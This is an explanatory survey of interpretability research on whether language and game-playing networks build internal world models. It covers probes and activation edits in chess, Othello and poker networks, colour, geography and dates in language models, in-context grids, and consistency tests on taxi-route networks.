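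Suppose a game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and the researchers add "f1". White's bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it has probably lost track of what kind of piece is on f1, since no bishop can make that move. If it predicts g2, it has probably lost track of the white pawn there.

The test used 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game. After training on 200,000 games, the network chose a legal square 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for another piece that could legally move. With 15,000 training games, these figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. The other pieces are harder partly because they often have no sensible move, so the training games contain few similar moves.

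When the network trained on 15,000 games predicted where the next piece would move, 168 of its 1,000 predictions were impossible for that kind of piece, and another 48 were blocked by a piece in the way. With 200,000 training games, only one was impossible for that kind of piece and ten were blocked. When a predicted move is blocked, the network may have failed to track the blocking piece, or it may have encoded that piece's position correctly but failed to apply the rule, and the output alone can't distinguish the two.

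Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether the network could locate pieces, by giving it a letter such as N for knight and checking whether it output a knight's square. The test required adding piece letters to 15% of the moves in the large training set. The network then output the square of a suitable piece at least 99.6% of the time. But the letters had given it some information about the board during training, so this result doesn't show what it could have learned from the moves alone.

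### The board inside a chess network

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) applied the Othello researchers' probes and edits to chess. He trained two transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. They read the games one character at a time, in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This gives the piece and its destination but usually not its starting square, so the network has to infer which knight moved.

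The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network 99.8%. Against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, they scored 46% and 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. That level has an Elo rating of about 1300 (Elo ratings measure players' strength from their results). In a sample of 100 games, none matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't replaying games from memory.

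Linear probes then classified each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece, six for each side. As with Othello, they worked when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black. The table gives the best accuracy for these probes and for a skill probe described below.

| Network | Squares | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
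| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

A probe can do quite well on an untrained network because half the squares start empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. But these easy squares don't explain how well probes do on trained networks. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that excluding empty squares and the initial position lowered a chess probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98.

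To test whether the networks use their internal board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. He chose a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn" on that square from the network's activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. He did this in 5,000 positions, sampled five moves in each, and checked whether they would be legal if the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% for the 16-layer network. Without it, the network failed mostly because it still moved the piece that was supposed to be gone.

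An edit that merely stopped the network from moving the pawn would also raise this figure, since most moves by other pieces are legal with or without it. However, only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving to the pawn's square. These moves are the best evidence that the edit emptied the square. The result is less clean than the one for Othello, because these moves are a small share of the total and the edit also made the network's encoding of other pawns less distinct.

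In the 8-layer network, editing only the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, while editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, probed only the last layer of their chess networks. They found that the activation changes that affect the decoded board are almost unrelated to the ones that affect the next token. This doesn't contradict Karvonen's results from editing earlier layers, because a network may no longer use the board by its last layer.

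Balogh and Jelasity also looked at illegal moves the networks made without any edit. They played White against each network, choosing moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. If an illegal move comes from a mistaken board, it should be legal on that board. For a network trained on Karvonen's Lichess games, only 19.3% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. Most of these errors therefore don't seem to come from misrepresenting the board, although a probe of the middle layers would be a fairer test.

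### The strength of the players

Karvonen also looked for the White player's rating in the activations between turns 25 and 35. A probe trained to estimate the rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. This comparison is hard to interpret because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe will usually be close. He therefore trained another probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right about 90% of the time on the trained networks and 70% on the untrained ones.

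This matters to the dispute because player skill, unlike the board position, isn't fully determined by the rules and the moves. A strong player and a weak one could make exactly the same moves, and the training text didn't include ratings. Estimating skill helps the network predict moves only because skill shaped them. If Black leaves a queen undefended, a strong player will almost certainly take it, while a beginner may not notice. The network can assign better probabilities if it has inferred the player's strength from earlier moves.

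So the network has to infer something about the source of the text, and it can't check the answer. Applying the rules correctly to every move always gives the right board, but even the best possible estimate of skill will be wrong about a master who happens to play badly for 25 turns. If the network represents the player's skill, it can therefore misrepresent that skill even when researchers don't intervene.

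To find out whether this information affects the moves, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. The table shows the resulting scores against Stockfish. (He limited Stockfish's search differently in these games, so the unedited scores don't quite match the ones above.)

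| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the skill vector made the networks play terribly, yet over 98% of their moves remained legal. Adding it helped only slightly in games from the normal starting position, but more than doubled the 16-layer network's score in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill.

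This is a misrepresentation only if the state means "this player is weak", since no weak player made those moves. If it means "the moves so far were weak", the network made no mistake. Buckner raised the same problem for theories that base content on a state's history. The edits don't help to choose between the readings, because making the network play worse fits both. Researchers could try games in which a strong player takes over after a random opening. If the decoded skill rose as soon as the good moves began, the state would seem to track the current player more than the average quality of the game.

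*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how skill might affect the choice of move. It studied Maia-2, which predicts human moves from the board and the players' ratings, in positions where the network blundered when given a low rating and found the best move when given a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the final output layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. So a low rating seems to change how Maia-2 uses its information about the position, without removing that information. Karvonen's network may work similarly, since its skill probe was most accurate in the last layer. But results from Maia-2 can't show that a network infers skill, because its users supply the rating.

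### Poker and hidden cards

In Texas Hold'em poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. An opponent's betting makes some private cards more likely than others, but doesn't reveal which ones she holds. Suppose she has a strong hand with probability 0.3, and raises 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% of the time with a weak one. The chance of a raise is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If she raises, the probability that her hand is strong rises to 0.24/0.38, about 63%. If she follows the same habits on the next round, the chance of another raise is about 58%.

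The general formula is

p(x | h) = Σ p(x | z, h) p(z | h)

where x is the next action, h is the history of play, and the sum runs over every possible hidden state z, such as each set of cards the opponents could hold. The term p(z | h) gives the probability of each hidden state after that history, and researchers call the whole set of these probabilities a belief state. A network that predicts poker well needs some way to take account of it.

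Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, looked for such estimates in a network with GPT-2's design. They trained it on more than two million hands played by six simulated players with varied styles. Its training task was to fill in tokens removed from the record of a hand, so it isn't strictly a sequence-prediction network.

The researchers probed for hand rank, the category of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. They also probed for equity, a simulation-based estimate of a hand's chance of winning. The network was not shown the other players' private cards. The nonlinear probe's equity estimates correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, accounting for about a third of the variation.

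These results are much weaker evidence than those from chess. Kamel and colleagues report no untrained baseline, and hand rank is a function of cards that appear in the input, so the nonlinear probe may itself have computed the rank. This is more of a concern because the probes did best in the earliest layers, whereas in Othello accuracy rose over most of the layers.

Decoding equity also doesn't show that the network estimates what its opponents hold. If the simulation deals the unseen cards at random, a hand's equity depends only on the visible cards and the number of opponents, so a pair of aces is strong however the others have bet. A better test would probe for the probability of particular opposing hands and check whether it changes after a raise. Kamel and colleagues describe such probes, and edits to the decoded beliefs, as part of their programme, but they report no edits. The poker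 study therefore doesn't yet support the premise that a network uses the information it carries.

### Tests of outputs compared with probes

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, tested GPT-4o using only its outputs. They gave it the moves of 10,000 Lichess games, each cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write the resulting board position in a standard notation.

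The researchers scored the answers by generating random sequences of four moves that were legal on GPT-4o's board and calculating the share that were also legal on the real one. Counting correct squares would be a poor measure, because a board that lacks only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but isn't a possible chess position. The score was about 0.6 for the shortest games and fell to 0.015 for the longest. If the same share of moves matched at every step, these scores would mean that about 88% of moves matched in the shortest games (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6) and about 35% in the longest.

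Yet Harang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's chance of producing a legal next move stayed close to one. Writing out a board is a different task from continuing a game, and a model could use information about the board in one but not the other. Harang and colleagues accept that a failure doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the position, because it may have trouble with the notation or the wording of the request. Toshniwal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking only for the next token, which their network had learned to predict.

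Researchers can also train a network to output the board. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) does this with 10 million games. This method shows how well a given design can track a position when the training data include the correct board after every move, but not whether learning to predict moves would have led the network to track the board.

Output tests are better than probes at showing what a model can do with its information, since a probe may recover a board that the model never uses. Output tests are less useful against anti-representationalists, who can accept that a system succeeds and dispute only how it does so. When Toshniwal and colleagues' network moves a bishop through a pawn, a probe of the middle layers could show whether the pawn is missing from the decoded board. If it is missing, restoring it with an edit would test whether its absence caused the mistake.

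## 2021–2026: colour, space and time in language models

A program can work out the position in any Othello or chess game from its moves, so researchers know exactly what board to look for in a network. Ordinary text doesn't follow rules like those of a game, but it mentions colours, cities and dates. Researchers can look up how these are related in the world and compare those relations with a language model's activations.

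### Colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether networks trained only on text arrange colour words in a similar way to the colours in CIELAB. This colour space has coordinates for lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The further apart two points are, the more different the colours look to people. The study covered three networks, including BERT, trained to fill in hidden words, and ELECTRA, trained to spot replaced ones. Neither is a sequence-prediction network in the strict sense.

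The researchers calculated an average position in CIELAB for each of 18 common colour words, using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They ran sentences such as "the skirt is red" through the networks and averaged the activations for each colour word. For every word, they then ranked the other 17 by similarity, once in CIELAB and once in the activations.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If "violet" is closer to "purple" than to "olive" in both spaces, that pair of distances counts as an agreement. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The researchers also fitted a linear map from the activations to the CIELAB coordinates. They scored it by the share of variance it explained, minus the share it explained after they shuffled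 the colours.

| Source of the word's numbers | Kendall's τ | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Word co-occurrence, best version | 0.17 | 0.72 |

A τ of 0.24 means that the two rankings agree on about 62% of pairs, a weak match but better than the 50% expected by chance.

The last two rows matter most for the dispute. The co-occurrence method only lists how strongly a colour word tends to appear near every other word in a large collection of text. FastText is an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. BERT beats plain co-occurrence but is hardly better than fastText on the first measure, even though the comparison uses BERT's best layer. Much of the resemblance to colour space is therefore already present in how people use colour words. Abdou and colleagues also found that words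 common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", fitted the colour space less well.

### Maps and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in models that others had already trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. They studied Llama-2 at three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and several smaller models called Pythia. Williams writes incorrectly that they trained their models on texts about places and events.

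The researchers ran the names of places, people, works and headlines through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the matching row of Y holds its true latitude and longitude, or its date. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise in the training data, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The table shows R², the share of the variation in location or date that the probes explained for names they had not been trained on.

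| Dataset | Names | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

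Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better, reaching 0.926 for world places in the largest model. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to Pythia's training on 300 billion tokens instead of two trillion.

A high R² from a probe that predicts the locations of places around the world doesn't prove that the model contains a map. If the model encodes only which country each place is in, the probe could learn one pair of coordinates for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. Its R² could still be high, because much of the variation in location is between countries. The probe would then be supplying the geography, which it learned from the true coordinates.

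Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on whole countries left out of its training data. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it didn't. The probe put the omitted countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. When they left out boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing. Leaving out centuries made almost no difference to the error in dating historical figures (0.115 against 0.119).

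Gurnee and Tegmark call the result for countries "weak evidence" that the model itself has learned the features the probe extracts. They accept that the model could instead store a hierarchy of memberships, with places belonging to countries and countries to continents. A probe could then use the information that a place is in South America, for example, to locate it roughly, even if the probe's training data included no other place in the same country.

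They also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date. In the smallest Llama-2, one neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers fixed its activity at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. This intervention had the right kind of effect, though on only three examples. When they switched the same neuron off, eight of the ten predictions that suffered most were of things other than dates, mainly words in titles and names. Perhaps the year helps the model identify an album, or perhaps the neuron has other functions.

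When the researchers switched off a neuron that tracked location, the model became less likely to name "Europe" as the region where Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes. But they didn't test whether moving a city on the decoded map would make the model place it in a different country, which would be the counterpart of flipping an Othello disc.

### Nearby cities in the same texts

Goldstein and Levinstein think the clear organisation of these maps suggests more than statistical association. But the maps look clear partly because they plot each place where a probe predicts it to be, and the probe was trained on real coordinates. Statistical association alone could also produce a map.

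Suppose newspapers often mention Leeds and Bradford together, Leeds and London less often, and Leeds and Osaka hardly ever. If we treat frequent mention together as closeness, we can use multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane so that the distances between them fit these frequencies as closely as possible. Leeds will end up near Bradford and far from Osaka. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from word co-occurrence. Louwerse and Benesh (2012) argued that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* likewise encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth.

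Gurnee and Tegmark reply that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, whereas their own recovered the locations of tens of thousands of places. This is a fair point about accuracy, but a model trained on two trillion tokens should also have much better word statistics than those studies had. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report how well word statistics from a comparable amount of text would locate the same places. Abdou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for colours, and it removed most of the networks' apparent advantage.

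According to Williams, the rival explanation matters for representation because a network's states may match the world only by matching the statistics of language, which in turn match the world. If the network succeeds by using its match with the statistics, its match with geography is a by-product. This could be true even if the network hasn't memorised its training text, since its states could capture how certain important groups of words are used.

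People write about neighbouring towns together because the towns are close to each other, so the activations covary with location even if they track only the statistics of text. Williams's point is about what, if anything, the activations represent, and whether the model succeeds because they correspond to those statistics or to the towns' locations.

Cases where word co-occurrence and geographical distance diverge would help to decide between the two readings. London and New York probably appear together in texts more often than London and many towns much closer to it. If a model's activations place London near New York, they reflect how often the names appear together. If the activations place the cities far apart, and the model's answers about distance change when researchers shift one city's position in the activations, the geographical reading is much better supported. A sceptic could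 still say that texts also contain statements about distance, and that the model has learned these as well.

### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, set out to show that language models use their spatial information. They probed two models, including GPT-Neo, which predicts the next word. They then edited GPT-Neo's activations for a city's name in small steps guided by a probe's error, much as Li and colleagues had done for Othello. Some edits moved the decoded location towards the city's true coordinates, and others moved it away.

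In one test, researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the city's represented location in an earlier layer towards its true location made the classifier more accurate, moving it in the opposite direction made the classifier less accurate, and adding random noise had no effect. When they changed Tokyo's represented coordinates to those of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change its answer. The edited information therefore reaches the last layer, but this doesn't show that GPT-Neo uses it to choose words, because the researchers had added the classifier themselves.

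The other test measured how accurately GPT-Neo itself continued a sentence saying that a city "is located in the country of". Its accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true coordinates, and fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates helped little because the model was already close to the best it could do. But if accuracy fell by 50 points to nearly zero, it must have started at around 50%, and correct locations should have corrected many of the wrong answers if the model worked out countries from coordinates. The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any large disturbance makes a network worse, and the researchers report a random-noise control for the classifier but not for this test.

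The experiment also does not separate geography from word statistics. Critics can call the earlier findings "mere correlation" because the model may not use the decoded information, or because the information may be about words rather than places. Chen and colleagues address only the first objection. If GPT-Neo's states reflect which names appear together, moving the state for Tokyo towards the one for Buenos Aires also moves it towards the words that usually accompany South American cities. "Argentina" should therefore become more likely whether the states encode geography or word statistics.

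### Grids built from a prompt

Researchers can control the statistics completely by making up a world and describing it only in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid, where each word's neighbours are the ones directly beside, above or below it. A program moved from word to word many times, choosing a neighbour at random at each step. The researchers gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to continue it with a valid neighbour. The model could not have learned from its training data that "apple" was next to "sand".

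As the list grew, the average activations for the words came to form a grid. To measure this, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. Suppose "apple", "sand" and "math" lie in a row, in that order, and each has a single activation value: 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The two neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 = 2, out of 6 for all three pairs. If "sand" and "math" swap values, the neighbouring pairs contribute 4 + 1 = 5 out of the same 6. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before predictions improved sharply.

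Word statistics are even harder to rule out as an explanation here than they were for cities, because two words are neighbours on the grid exactly when one can follow the other in the prompt. A model could also continue the list by finding an earlier "sand" and copying the word after it, without tracking the whole layout. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested these possibilities with prompts that mixed walks through two different layouts. At intermediate mixtures, the activations encoded both layouts at once in separate directions, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Replacing late-layer activations in one run with those from another almost completely transferred the preference for one layout. The researchers conclude that the model probably infers the structure and copies transitions in parallel.

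### Encoded but unused

A model with a usable map of the grid should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this on four models whose activations they could inspect. The models usually gave a valid neighbour when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Yet their activations during the walk matched the grid about equally well in both conditions.

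In a harder task, the prompt contained the walk and then pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two squares down". If a column of the grid reads apple, sand, math, cloud, this rule pairs "apple" with "math". The model had to apply the rule to a new word. It couldn't find the answer by copying a transition from the walk, because words two squares apart never follow each other there. The models did best on the 4x4 grid, where they were right about 40% of the time.

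The models could often learn the rule itself. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models answered correctly more than 75% of the time on the same grid. The researchers found that the words' activations matched the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk, as if the layout had weakened by the time the model had to use it. They call such encodings "inert" because a probe can decode them but they play no causal role in the model's answer.

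Lepori and colleagues also gave the task to Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' activations. Models released since may do better.

An inert encoding is the language-model version of Millière and Buckner's pond, which carries traces of a word without using them. But in September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that changing the prompt can lead a model to use such an encoding. Nine models did better on the test when they were first given up to 32 worked examples, each with its own walk, its own pairs and a correct answer. The examples usually had the same shape of grid as the test but put different words on it, so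 the models couldn't copy the answer from them.

Worked examples didn't make the layout any easier to decode, so the models hadn't improved by building a better grid. But probes trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them, which means that the grid now lay along different directions in activation space.

To test whether the models used the grid, the researchers erased it from the activations by removing the differences between words along the directions that the probe relied on. They retrained the probe and repeated the erasure many times, in case the models had other copies. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Erasing the grid did more damage than the control, and the gap was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. The control rules out general disruption as the cause of the extra damage, but the erased directions may also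 have carried other useful information.

So a probe can do equally well on two states when only one of them contributes much to the answer. Anyone who holds that a representation needs a consumer must then decide whether the unused grid already represents the layout or starts to do so only when worked examples lead the model to use it. A hiker's map represents the huts even while it is in her rucksack, because somebody drew it to help people find them. Nobody designed the grid, so anyone who claims that it represents the layout while unused would have to find its purpose in the model's training.

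Worked examples also helped ordinary language models choose legal moves in Othello, but Matsutani and colleagues report only the moves for that task, not any edits. On the grids, they don't attribute all of the improvement to greater use of the encoded layout. The examples may also have taught the models shortcuts, such as ruling out words that can't be the answer.

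## 2024–2026: evidence that the learned models are partial or incoherent

Some language models encode the layout of a grid but hardly use it. Starting in 2024, researchers also found networks that predict almost perfectly but handle the same situation inconsistently.

### What a probe score leaves open

A probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers compare probe results from trained and untrained networks. Even a linear probe can do some of the computation, because it has thousands of weights if the network's activations have thousands of entries.

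In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Suppose a probe labels each word of a text as a noun, a verb or something else. For the control task, researchers assign one of these labels at random to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appears. The network can't have encoded these random labels, so the probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. A score of 97% on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about what the network encodes if the probe also scores 95% on the random ones, and much stronger evidence if it scores only 60% on them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity.

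Control tasks of this kind detect memorising by the probe, which is a risk with words because the same words recur. Othello boards rarely repeat after the opening, so a probe that wasn't reading the board from the network would have to calculate it. An untrained network is a better control for Othello, and Li and colleagues used one.

### A definition of a learned world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, which Kenneth Li wrote with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, builds such checks into a definition. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a function g such that

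g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. For Othello, w is a game, α(w) is the list of moves, φ(w) is the board and g is a linear probe. Both g and φ have to be simple, since a complicated g could do all the work. The match need only be approximate.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the data. The board in Othello-GPT meets this condition, because no weighted sum of the moves gives the owner of every disc. The map in Llama-2 may not, because word co-occurrence already contains a rough linear model of geography. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function recovers it from the network's output, which excludes a network trained to write out the board. A world model is "causal" if it predicts some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines the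 whole output. A "local" world model works only for some inputs, and the three researchers suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones.

On this definition, a program can perform perfectly without having a world model. For example, it could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, and it would contain no model of the game. A world model also doesn't have to explain everything a network does. The three researchers think many networks combine a world model with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give the right answer.

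### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Edits had shown that Othello-GPT uses its encoded board, but not how it computes the board or derives the legal moves from it. In 2024, another group of researchers looked for the answer in individual neurons by measuring how far each neuron's output pushed the activations along the probe's directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

The squares A4, B4, C4 and D4 form a line from the edge of the board to the centre. One neuron in the second layer activates when the opponent has just played on A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. It pushes the coding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is usually correct, because a disc placed at the end of a full line often captures the discs along it. A neuron in the first layer blocks the second-layer neuron if B4 doesn't appear earlier in the transcript.

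The rule sometimes fails because A4 may have been legal only by capturing discs in another direction, in which case B4 or C4 can still be "mine". The network then needs more layers to code the square correctly. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The decoded state of a square often changed back and forth over the first five layers, as one would expect if the network adds up many imperfect rules.

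The researchers found much more about how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that make some move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected arrangements for a single move, with an F1 above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the arrangements, and lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raised this to 90.6%. Switching off the neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15%. The researchers suggest that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities of the legal moves, which training on random games rewards.

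Local rules explain much of how the network finds legal moves, but the researchers worked out only one rule for captures in detail. They concluded that the network probably computes the board with a "bag" of independent heuristics, but couldn't rule out that it also has a compact general method.

The distinction between heuristics and an algorithm is also less clear than it seems. Any program that finds legal moves has to check the lines around every empty square, and if a computer ran all these checks at once, they would look like many unrelated local rules. The rule about A4 changes how the network encodes three squares, so the heuristics describe how the network forms its representation of the board. They are evidence against a single general procedure for captures, but not against the board representation itself.

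### Two tests of consistency

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks by examining only their predictions. They studied systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. What can happen next depends only on the current state, regardless of how the system reached it.

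Suppose players drop discs into a left or a right column, each of which can hold two discs, and we write a game as a list of L's and R's. The sequences LR and RL both leave one disc in each column, so the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. A network that accepts RL as a continuation after LR but not after RL fails the test.

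The distinction test checks whether the network treats different states differently. After L there is one disc in the left column, and after R there is one in the right. Both columns are still open in either case, so the legal next moves are the same. But the continuation LL is legal after R and illegal after L, where it would put three discs in the left column. LRL and RLL are also legal only after R. Recall is the share of these three continuations that the network accepts after R and rejects after L. Precision is the share of all continuations the network accepts after R and rejects after L that are in fact legal only after R.

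A network that always gives every column the same probability does not track the board. It passes the compression test because it treats all sequences alike, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. If the columns were taller, checking only whether its next move is legal would miss this failure. With seven columns that each hold up to 1,000 discs, a network that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

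Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks they had trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths randomly varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The researchers also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. A network counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1%.

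| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks chose a legal next direction almost 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, so by the usual standards it had learned the map.

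The case against anti-representationalism relies mainly on the Othello network trained on random games. That network passes both tests, so the paper's general claim that its networks have incoherent world models doesn't apply to it.

The low scores of some other networks may partly reflect what they learned to predict. A network trained on championship games gives very little probability to legal moves that no strong player would make, and the tests count these moves as rejected. The network could give them low probability even if it represented them as legal.

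### Detours

Vafa and colleagues tested whether each taxi network could find another way, as a driver who knows the streets can when one is closed. They replaced some of the network's directions with other legal ones and let it continue. With no detours, 99% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were valid. This fell to 69% when each direction had a 1% chance of being replaced at random, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its directions were replaced, and 74% of the time when three-quarters were.

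The Othello networks differed in a similar way. For the network trained on championship games, replacing 1% of moves reduced the share of fully legal games from 100% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 5%. For the network trained on random games, the share stayed at 96% or above even when half the moves were replaced.

These results partly answer the objection about unlikely moves, because after a detour the network only has to continue legally from where it is, by whichever route it prefers. A working map would help it do this even if networks trained on shortest routes have rarely seen a driver go the wrong way.

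The network trained on random walks handled detours well but failed the compression test for half the states. It passed every time when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next direction, so its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations. They also reconstructed the map implied by its routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Adding random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, produced a map much closer to the real one, which rules out occasional slips as the explanation. The network might still have learned most streets correctly but sometimes lose track of its position, which would make each later direction seem to require a street that doesn't exist.

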